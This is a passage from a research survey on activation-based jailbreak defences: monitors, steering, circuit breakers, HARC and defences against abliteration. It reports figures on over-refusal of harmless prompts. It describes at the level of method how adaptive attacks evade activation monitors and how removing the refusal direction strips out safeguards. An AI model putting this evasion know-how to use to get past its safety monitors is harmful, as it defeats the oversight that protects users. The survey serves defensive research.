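When Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests. It took an average of about 515 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. That works out to more than 7,000 steps per success, compared with about 80 for JBShield. A higher step limit might not have helped much, because successful attempts took 181 steps on average, while most of the others ran to the limit of 600.

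The attacks could get the model to comply about 95% of the time but rarely evaded RTV. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between suppressing refusal and imitating a harmless prompt. This is a little puzzling, because harmless prompts don't produce refusals either. The difficulty of controlling several layers at once may matter more. In the attack on JBShield, the activations lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32.

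These results come from one model, and RTV's designers also designed the attacks on it. JBShield also did well at first, but did worse when someone else tested it. Researchers have written many papers on evading activation monitors, and have often succeeded when they had full access.

### Monitors in very small models

Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, studied monitors based on a different way of reading activations. The Jacobian lens resembles the logit lens but also estimates what the remaining layers will do:

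word scores = U J(ℓ) h(ℓ)

J(ℓ) describes the average effect, over many texts, of a small change at layer ℓ on the final activation. U converts the final activation into word scores. The basic monitor reads the last token of the prompt and counts the safety-related words among the 100 highest-scoring words at each layer. Its threshold is set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

The main experiments used three models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 50 harmful requests per model. A limited check on a model with 9 billion parameters used 15 requests. In the table, success means only that the model began its answer with an affirmative phrase.

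| Model size | Success, monitor ignored | Alarms | Success, monitor targeted | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 48% | 22% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 84% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 9 billion | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The basic monitor failed even when the attacker didn't target it, except in the smallest model, where it raised a few alarms. When the attacker targeted it, those alarms disappeared, and the drop in the attack's success was within the margin of error. Monitors that read the last eight tokens of the prompt, or averaged over the response, didn't do much better.

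Mosafer concludes that only a learned monitor, a small classifier trained on the word counts from each layer, resisted an attack aimed at it. Such attacks succeeded 7% of the time on the 0.5-billion model and never on the other two. But in the same comparison, attacks that ignored the monitor succeeded only 13% of the time on the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models and never on the 135-million model. Based on the percentages, each test appears to have used about 15 prompts, so the two kinds of attack differ by one success on the 0.5-billion model, two on the 1.5-billion model and none on the 135-million model.

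The learned monitor also flagged none of the attacks. It flagged 13%, 53% and 0% of plain harmful prompts on the same three models. A monitor that rarely flags anything gives an attacker little to evade, so this is weak evidence that learned monitors are more robust. An attempt to train the smallest model so that attacks would show up on the basic monitor also failed when Mosafer attacked the retrained model.

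Most of the "successful" answers were not very harmful. For the three smaller models, one judge model rated between 0% and 13% of the outputs as harmful, although a stricter judge rated 47% as harmful in one case. The study is a useful warning about monitors that read only the end of a prompt, but it provides little evidence about detectors in today's large models.

### What an attacker gives up

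Defenders can reply that nearly all these attackers had a full copy of the detector. Users of a hosted model can't see the detector's scores, and can't calculate them without the model's activations. They may learn whether the system blocked an answer, but they get no such feedback if the detector only marks conversations for later review. Each failed attempt could also lead to an investigation or a ban.

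Anthropic's red-teamers worked without a copy of its cascade and found only one high-risk vulnerability. But hiding a detector's scores from attackers may not be enough to protect it, and Google's researchers warn that their techniques do little against adaptive attacks.

An attacker without access could practise on another model, but the attack may not carry over. In Mosafer's tests, suffixes that jailbroke one model never jailbroke a different one. The risk is greater when a company hosts an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same model and reproduce any detector that doesn't rely on a secret.

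Aremu and colleagues propose an activation watermark that adds such a secret. They fine-tune the model so that its activations move along a secret random direction when a response breaks the rules, and the detector measures movement in that direction. An attacker who knows the method can practise only with a different random direction, which will be almost at right angles to the real one because the activation space has so many dimensions.

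At a false positive rate of 1%, adaptive attacks evaded every detector without a secret key at least 79% of the time, and evaded the watermark, which has one, less than half as often. One of the other detectors was a probe trained on the same data and layers as the watermark, so the key probably accounts for much of the improvement. But even attacks that weren't adapted to the watermark evaded it between 34% and 68% of the time, depending on the kind of attack.

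Defenders can also combine detectors that fail in different ways, as Anthropic does with its probe and text classifier. Mosafer's results give this approach some support, since attacks that targeted the learned monitor set off the basic one 13% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. However, those attacks weren't designed to evade both monitors, and attacks that were might have succeeded.

Evading a detector may also slow the attacker down or make the answers less useful. RTV slowed attackers a lot, but the attacks on HiddenDetect still jailbroke the models 81% and 90% of the time. The size of these effects seems to depend on the detector, so a defender has to measure them.

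A direct test would give groups of equally skilled attackers different levels of access to one complete system. One group would know nothing about the detectors, another would know the method, a third would see each decision, a fourth would see the scores, and the last would have a full copy of the system. Every group would have the same budget. The defenders would fix the false positive rate in advance on realistic traffic, including harmless requests that look alarming. Judges would count only unflagged answers that were harmful and nearly as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

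The researchers would then compare how quickly each group's successes accumulate as the number of allowed attempts grows, with and without bans for flagged attempts. Hiding the scores provides lasting protection if attackers who see only decisions remain far behind those with a full copy, but it only delays them if they catch up after a few thousand more attempts. Repeating the test with each detector switched off in turn would show how much combining them adds.

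## Whether to watch the pattern or change the model

A detector leaves the protected model as it is and blocks whatever it flags. The alternative is to change the model's activations or weights so that a jailbreak no longer gets a harmful answer. Some defences covered earlier do this, including the suppression of hijacked attention, SafeTuning and the correction that pulls outlying activations back. Against such a defence, an attacker who escapes notice still has to get the altered model to write the harmful answer.

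But a change that applies to every conversation can also damage harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example. Adding a refusal direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on every prompt made the model refuse every jailbreak in the test, but it also cut the share of safe prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 4%. The safe prompts came from XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that look alarming.

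### Steering every prompt

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a gentler version of the same idea. It records the last token's activation for harmful and harmless prompts, without using any jailbreaks, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these activations vary most. If the two groups differ strongly, this direction runs roughly from one to the other, much like a difference-in-means direction.

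A few entries in the direction were much larger than the rest, so the researchers kept only the largest 5% and set the others to zero. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, that leaves about 205 to adjust. The steering rule is

h′ = h + α (d ⊙ m)

where d is the direction, m has a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If d is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.1), m keeps the two largest entries and α is 2, the rule adds (1.8, 0, −0.8, 0) to the activation.

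The steering strength α controls the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two requests: one for a letter celebrating a colleague's biracial marriage, and a disguised one about how to write racist letters. Without steering, the model answered both. At a strength of 0.28, it wrote the friendly letter and refused the disguised request. At 0.51, it refused both.

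The method reduced attack success on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, without noticeably slowing them down. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 0% on Llama 3 70B and from 45.5% to 21.9% on Gemma 2 9B. An attack counted as successful only if the judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so partly harmful answers counted as blocked. The method also helped when attacks ran directly against the steered model. On Llama 2 7B, for example, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 17%.

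Shen and colleagues measured side effects mainly by the quality of answers to ordinary requests, few of which look alarming. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal more directly, using XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. In the table, the first number is the average success rate of seven attacks and the second is the share of harmless prompts refused. The last two rows show newer methods.

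| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 5.6% | 58.6% / 5.0% | 69.7% / 13.7% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4% / 8.6% | 30.4% / 6.8% | 58.4% / 16.7% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% / 2.1% | 8.3% / 8.9% | 14.1% / 7.2% |
| TERM | 3.0% / 1.4% | 1.6% / 0.6% | 10.7% / 6.8% |

On Llama, Jailbreak Antidote prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and refused three more of every 100 harmless prompts. On Gemma, it increased refusals of harmless prompts by about the same amount but prevented far fewer attacks. When Sheng and colleagues tested it on XSTest alone, the share of safe prompts that went unanswered rose more, from 7.6% to 15.2% on Llama and from 18.0% to 29.2% on Gemma. The two teams may have applied it at different strengths.

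### Steering that depends on the prompt

Newer methods try to steer jailbreaks strongly and leave harmless prompts alone. *AdaSteer* (2025) uses two directions, one towards refusal and one towards compliance, and adjusts the strength of each for every input. It pushes jailbreaks strongly towards refusal and harmless prompts towards an answer. This may explain why Llama and Gemma refused fewer harmless prompts with AdaSteer than with no defence.

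AlphaSteer replaces the fixed direction with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their first number and their second is 0, while harmful ones have a second number near 1. A matrix that multiplies r by the second number then adds nothing to harmless activations and about r to harmful ones. In a real model, Δ ignores the directions in which harmless activations vary and uses the remaining ones.

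This reduced attack success from 52% to 8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the model still answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, attack success fell from 75% to 2%, and the model answered 79.2% of the safe prompts, down from 82.0%. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

This kind of steering has a built-in detector, so it can make the same mistakes as a detector. It pushes the model only weakly towards refusal when a jailbreak's activation looks harmless, and it may push too strongly when a harmless prompt is unusual. Another method in the same comparison, CAST, steers the model only when a prompt's activation is similar enough to those of known malicious prompts. With CAST, all three models scored 0% on two maths tests, apparently because it treated the problems as malicious.

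TERM doesn't use a refusal direction at all. As the model writes, TERM measures how widely one layer spreads its attention and compares this with the spread while the model was reading the end of the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than before, TERM scales down what the layer adds to the residual stream for recent tokens:

h′(out) = h(in) + ω (h(out) − h(in))

At ω = 1, the layer works normally, and at ω = 0 it adds nothing. The minimum, ω = −1, reverses the layer's contribution. This reversal is essential, because without it 58.3% of attacks on Llama still succeeded, almost as many as with no defence.

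Reversing a layer's contribution surprisingly leads to refusals instead of nonsense. Dang and colleagues report that the reversal moved activations on GCG prompts towards the refusal direction and those on harmless XSTest prompts away from it. The benefit varies a lot between models. Attack success fell from 55.4% to 13.0% on Qwen3 1.7B but only from 33.3% to 31.6% on Qwen3 8B. The researchers chose the layer by how well it separated harmful requests from school maths problems, which differ in much more than harm. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

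### Circuit breakers

Steering has to run with every response. Other defences change the model's weights once, which alters its activations from then on. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, circuit breakers.

Refusal training makes a refusal likely but leaves the model able to write the harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the training. Zou and colleagues instead targeted the model's activations while it processes harmful text. Because many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, they hoped this approach would avoid the need to collect examples of every attack.

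They used two sets of training data. The first contained harmful answers, often without the requests, so that the model's refusals wouldn't get in the way. The second contained ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama, examples of proper refusals. For each text, they compared the activation in the original model, h(old), with that in the model under training, h(new), and computed one of two losses:

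harmful text: L₁ = max(0, cos(h(old), h(new)))

harmless text: L₂ = ‖h(old) − h(new)‖

Suppose some harmful text produces the activation (3, 4) in the original model. Before training, the new model produces the same activation, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns the activation to (4, −3), the two activations are at right angles, and the cosine and the loss are both 0. Later layers then receive a very different activation from the one they normally use to continue the harmful answer. Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0, it doesn't push the activation past a right angle.

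The other loss keeps harmless activations where they were. If one moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the loss is 0.5, and training pulls it back. The full loss is a weighted sum of L₁ and L₂. At first, all the weight is on L₁, but it gradually shifts until the two have equal weight by the end of training. The procedure took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Across nine attacks and plain harmful requests, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores for conversation, knowledge and reasoning barely changed. But Llama refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%, and Mistral refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%.

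### What later tests of circuit breakers found

Zou and colleagues focused on single-message attacks. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated attacks that built up over several turns succeeded against the Llama model Zou and colleagues had modified, only slightly fewer than against the original model.

*D-Judge* (2026) reports a better result for circuit breakers, which reduced average attack success from 45.6% to 17.0% across five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different attacks and test requests, so the level of protection against multi-turn attacks is hard to determine, but it is clearly weaker than against single messages. Adding a defence that rewrites the model's replies, to disrupt the feedback an automated attacker relies on, reduced attack success to 3.0%.

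Researchers also disagree about how much skill the model loses. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, barely changed, from 78.6% to 78.5%. Chua and colleagues later trained their own version of Llama 3.1 8B with circuit breakers, and its score went from 74.4% to 74.8%. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, the same model's score fell from 81% to 48%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 96% to 17%.

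These losses probably depend on how each team trained its models, since circuit breakers can be added to Llama without harming its maths performance. Chua and colleagues also had trouble transferring the method to Qwen. The original recipe had little effect, and even with longer training and larger batches, attacks still succeeded much more often than on Llama.

### Training against worst-case activations

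Ordinary adversarial training gives a model altered text and trains it to respond safely. Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal, or latent, activations instead, to prepare it for activations that no prompt in the training data produces. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) alters the residual stream.

The method treats the model as two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations at some layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into an answer. Training alternates between two steps:

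1. With the weights fixed, search for the change δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes a harmful answer to x as likely as possible.
2. With that change in place, adjust the weights so that the safe answer becomes more likely.

The second step minimises the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), safe answer). The training also uses harmless examples.

Latent adversarial training is appealing because a jailbreak can affect the answer only by changing activations. If a model stays safe under every change up to length ε, it should resist any jailbreak that causes a smaller change at that layer, including one not yet invented. However, the search only approximates the worst change, and a jailbreak may cause a change larger than ε. Raising ε covers more attacks but may train the model to refuse when its activations no longer resemble those of a harmful request. Sheng, Dang and Chua all omit latent adversarial training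 from their main comparisons, so it is unclear how well it compares with newer methods.

### Harm and refusal before and during the answer

Chua and colleagues developed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, after studying which signals different attacks suppress. They used four directions. Two are the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues took from the prompt. The other two come from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

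harmfulness = average for harmful answers − average for harmless answers

refusal = average for refusals − average for harmful answers

A well-trained model rarely writes harmful answers to plain requests, so the researchers got such answers by ablating the refusal direction. They then plotted successful jailbreaks by their harm and refusal signals. The table shows where each kind lay in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

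| Input | Harm in prompt | Refusal in prompt | Both signals in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| DAN (persona) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (rewritten request) | Below harmless | High | High |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Low | Low | Weak, but distinct from harmless |

PAIR is unusual because it succeeds even though the refusal signal is high. He et al. found something similar in Llama 2, where PAIR did not weaken the main refusal head. A monitor that relies on a missing refusal signal to detect attacks would therefore miss these.

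The pattern varies between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR prompts had moderate to high levels of both signals, and the two directions taken from the answer overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 in one late layer. CodeAttack still looked harmless at the prompt.

Harm hidden in the prompt often becomes visible once the model starts writing, as with the disguised word "bomb" in Claude. Chua and colleagues conclude that by then the model has already committed to answering, so the refusal signal comes too late. HARC is meant to make the model refuse in response to that signal.

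### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC fine-tunes a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's total. At each selected layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the two prompt directions, which gives p(harm) and p(refusal). The losses are

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(refusal))

harmless prompt: max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal))

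If a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. If a harmless prompt has a harm signal of 0.1 and a refusal signal of −0.2, the loss is 0.1, so training lowers the harm signal slightly. The same losses apply to the answer, using the other two directions.

Each signal has its own term in the formula, so the link between them develops during training, as the model learns to produce both on harmful inputs and neither on harmless ones. Two more losses are used. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and the other keeps its word probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's. This last loss has ten times the weight of any other, because fine-tuning easily damages general ability.

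Chua and colleagues applied the losses to two layers at first and later to four. They chose layers where harm and refusal are most distinct from each other but each still matches its counterpart in the answer. Because training shifts the activations, they recalculated the directions every 200 steps. Training moved the DAN and PAIR prompts into the region of plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed near harmless ones because they had little harm signal to strengthen.

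The table compares HARC with other training methods. A judge model rated answers to four attacks on a scale of 1 to 5, and the harm score is the average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Chua and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but a score of 0.09 doesn't mean that 9% of attacks succeeded. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, maths, coding, following instructions and conversation.

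| Model and training | Harm score | CodeAttack alone | XSTest refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 66.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% | 63.0% |
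| Circuit breakers | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7% | 70.1% |
| HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC made both models safer, reduced refusals on XSTest and preserved their general ability. Its lead over circuit breakers on Llama is small, though, and it refused more harmless requests than circuit breakers on a second over-refusal test, CoCoNot (8.1% compared with 5.4%). Its lead on Qwen is larger, partly because circuit breakers worked poorly there.

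Chua and colleagues also trained versions without some of the losses. Without any coupling, the average score over three of the attacks was 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Full HARC reduced these to 0.120 and 0.173, so the coupling helps. But coupling the signals only in the prompt worked just as well on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. Also training on the answer's signals brought no clear gain in safety, even though those signals were the main discovery behind the method. It reduced XSTest refusals on Qwen from 5.7% to 2.6%, but on Llama the difference was about one prompt.

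Over-refusal also looks worse on larger models. HARC reduced the harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5 72B, with little change in average ability. But refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4% on Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% on Qwen. The researchers didn't test adaptive attacks aimed at the coupled directions.

### What each choice costs

If a detector doesn't flag a conversation, the user gets the model's unaltered answer. A company can also handle the detector's mistakes easily, by passing flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic does, or by adjusting the threshold without retraining the protected model. But the company has to choose that threshold, and a badly calibrated detector can be as disruptive as crude steering. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.6% of XSTest's safe prompts with JBShield, compared with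 8.0% without a defence. With another defence, SafeProbing, it refused 6.4%.

Changing the model's weights avoids the need to run a separate system alongside it. The changes also stay with the model when someone downloads it, which matters for open-weight models because a user can leave out a detector. But fine-tuning can undo them. In a test by Chua and colleagues, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC, while circuit breakers offered some resistance up to about 400. If the safety training makes the model worse at maths, users get wrong answers with no sign that a safety measure caused them.

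Steering falls between watching the pattern and changing the model. An operator can adjust its strength immediately or use different strengths for different products, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off.

A defender can also combine the approaches. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers changed activations sharply when they took effect. In one case, this happened while the model was still processing the start of a harmful answer that the researchers had written for it. They suggest using a probe to recognise this change, stop the response and tell the user why. Training could therefore make an attack easier to detect even if it doesn't fully prevent the harmful answer.

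### Comparing defences at equal over-refusal

A fair comparison would tune a detector, a steering method and a trained model until all three refuse the same share of harmless requests. Researchers would repeat this at several refusal rates, using both ordinary requests and harmless ones that look alarming. Attackers would have the same budget against each defence and know which one they faced. Researchers would then count harmful answers and test the models' skills, since changing a model can make it less capable without making it refuse more.

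Zou and colleagues ran a limited version of this comparison in 2024. They trained probes on the same data as their circuit breakers and stopped a response if the probe flagged any token in it. They set the probes' thresholds so that the models with probes refused roughly as many of 500 harmless requests from real users as the circuit-breaker models did. The table shows the average success rate over four attacks and plain harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests refused.

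| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% / 2.0% | 32.6% / 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% / 3.6% | 9.0% / 6.2% |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3% / 3.6% | 6.8% / 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% / 3.4% | 3.1% / 6.2% |

Circuit breakers performed better overall than the probes on both models, even though the probes had an easier test, with attackers who didn't know about them. The gap was fairly small on Mistral, where the neural-network probe did better than circuit breakers against hand-written jailbreaks and against an attack that alters the model's input directly.

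This result may not hold for current detectors. The 2024 probes read a single layer and could stop a response because of one odd token, while Anthropic's newer probe reads every layer and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. The refusal rates were also far too high for a large product. Anthropic's cascade would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, and at that rate a test with 500 harmless requests would produce 0.25 refusals on average.

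The newer studies don't fill this gap. Sheng and colleagues plot general usefulness against attacks blocked at different steering strengths, which is the right kind of comparison, but they include only steering methods. *SoK* includes detectors but doesn't compare them at the same refusal rate. Dang and colleagues rank defences by subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks blocked. This weights a percentage point of each equally, although harmless requests may outnumber attacks by thousands to one in real traffic.

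## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from knowing where the patterns are

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction to show that it controls refusal. Making the same change permanently in a model's weights produces an "abliterated" model, which rarely refuses. By November 2026, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had "abliterated" in their names.

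The same research helped companies build detectors that read a model's activations. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from it depends mostly on who runs the model. The host of a closed model can read activations that its users never see, but someone who downloads a model can read and change everything in it.

### What attackers have gained

According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July with that label or a similar one. These counts use different search terms and probably include many repackaged copies of the same model, so they are better evidence of growth than of the number of distinct models.

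In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 models whose safeguards others had weakened or removed, by abliteration or other means. These modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

Research on model internals is only partly responsible for this, because ordinary fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. But abliteration needs no training, and public tools now automate it. NPR reports that Hugging Face has more abliterated models than models that lost their safeguards in other ways. The research seems to have made an existing attack cheaper and much more common.

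A host's monitor misses most use of these models, because people mostly run them on their own computers. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models. Distribution is more concentrated than use. The top 5% of providers of modified models accounted for over 60% of downloads, so a platform could reduce the supply by acting against a small share of accounts, though users could still share the copies they already had.

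It is much less clear how much harm has followed. NPR found anecdotes, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a recommendation of an abliteration tool on a cybercrime forum. These show interest, but not that the models let anyone do something they couldn't have done otherwise.

Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the tools, told NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is an argument for accepting some misuse, even if the amount isn't small.

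### What hosts have gained

Attackers can partly offset the host's advantage in reading activations by studying similar open models. The CyberArk researchers, for instance, presented their analysis of open models partly as a way to find new jailbreaks.

Hosts can also respond faster than developers of open-weight models. When a weakness becomes public, a host can retrain its model or detector and switch every user to the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can fix only its next release, so an attacker can still use the weakness on any earlier release that someone has kept.

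Companies that host open-weight models for customers still run the computation, even though attackers can download the same weights. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal survives fine-tuning that removes refusal, so a host could check for harmful requests even if a customer had uploaded a model that never refuses.

### Teaching a model to refuse at greater length

For downloaded models, the remaining option is for developers to make refusal harder to remove before they release the model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models learn short, uniform refusals. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models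 on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary responses.

They then abliterated the original and retrained models, computing new refusal directions for each. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, before and after abliteration.

| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
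| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then damaged two of the retrained models more than the originals. Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its responses were no longer coherent. This damage helps defenders, because attackers want a model that is both compliant and capable. But the judge only classified responses as safe or unsafe, so some of the responses counted as refusals may have been incoherent text or harmless overviews.

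Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to a refusal signal spread over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, abliteration reduced this distance from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original model and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the retrained one. The smaller drop in the retrained model fits their explanation. But distance alone can't explain why that model kept refusing, because the original model had a larger distance after abliteration than the retrained model had before it, yet refused only a fifth of the questions.

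It is also unclear whether the length of the refusals matters, because training on thousands of additional short refusals might have helped too. Testing that would be a useful control. The attack removed only one direction at a time, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal. Two later comparisons of defences, described below, didn't include this defence, so the effect of longer refusals on a more determined attacker is still unknown.

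### Decoys and other defences

Another approach is to mislead the attacker's measurement. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, changed a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares averages then finds mostly the decoy. The cosine similarity between what the attacker finds and the real refusal direction is

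cos = r / √(r² + d²)

where r is the strength of the refusal signal in the comparison and d is the strength of the decoy. If the decoy is five times as strong, the similarity is only about 0.2. Removing the direction the attacker found should then leave most of the refusal mechanism in place.

The researchers compared this defence with six trained ones on Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, removing one direction led to harmful answers 85% of the time, and an automated tool that edits the weights raised this to 89%. The table shows four of the defences. In the repeated attack, the attacker measures the direction again after each removal, and the percentage given is the worst result over eight rounds.

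| Defence | One direction removed | Repeated attack | Automated tool | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT (trained with refusal signal removed) | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend (trained to reshape activations) | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

Every defence in the table nearly stopped the simplest attack, but all of them failed more than half the time against an attacker who kept trying. The figure for decoys under repeated attack comes from a version with more varied decoys. Adding decoys takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with hours for the trained defences, so a platform could apply them to many models. But the test excluded attackers who fine-tune the model, which can also remove refusal.

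This study also shows why attack and defence are hard to separate. To test their defence properly, Muhamed and colleagues had to develop a stronger version of the attack, and their explanation of why other defences fail could also help attackers. They argue that the defensive value outweighs this risk, and they didn't release any models with refusal removed.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a defence that replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts later layers to interpret them. Abliteration lowered Gemma 2 9B's refusal score, where higher scores mean a stronger tendency to refuse, from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and to −1.3 with it. The protected model still lost much of its tendency to refuse, and the defence cut its score on school maths problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. On Llama 3 8B, the defence harmed performance much less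 but also helped less. After abliteration, the refusal score was 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it.

Circuit breakers made almost no difference in Truong's test on Llama, although they did very well against the simplest attack in the table. These results may be compatible, because Truong measured the tendency to refuse, and circuit breakers can disrupt a harmful answer without making the model refuse.

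Other defences simulate the attack during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes one that removes the refusal direction at random, so that the model learns to refuse without it. According to the paper, removing it too rarely gives too little protection, while removing it too often makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. A similar method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reduced the success rate of abliteration, an attack that removes the refusal direction, from 93% to 49%. On two models that already had other defences, the method reduced the rate from 80% to 64% and from 76% to 55%.

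All of these defences work only if the developer applies them before the first release. As Truong points out, an attacker who has the unprotected weights can abliterate those instead. The defences can't protect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, though they could matter for more capable models released later.

There is little sign so far that new releases are consistently more resistant to having their refusals removed. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer model in five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful prompts. After refusal directions were removed, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. With another editing method, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only OLMo's increase after the removal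 of refusal directions was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Developers have had more than two years to respond to Arditi and colleagues' result, but Young's results don't show whether these developers tried.

### What a three-month gap means

If people can remove refusal from an open-weight model soon after its release, monitoring by hosts can contain a new ability only for about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

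Epoch AI estimates from its own index that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger in practice, since *How far behind are open models?* found an earlier gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Developers may do better on public tests because they can prepare for them.

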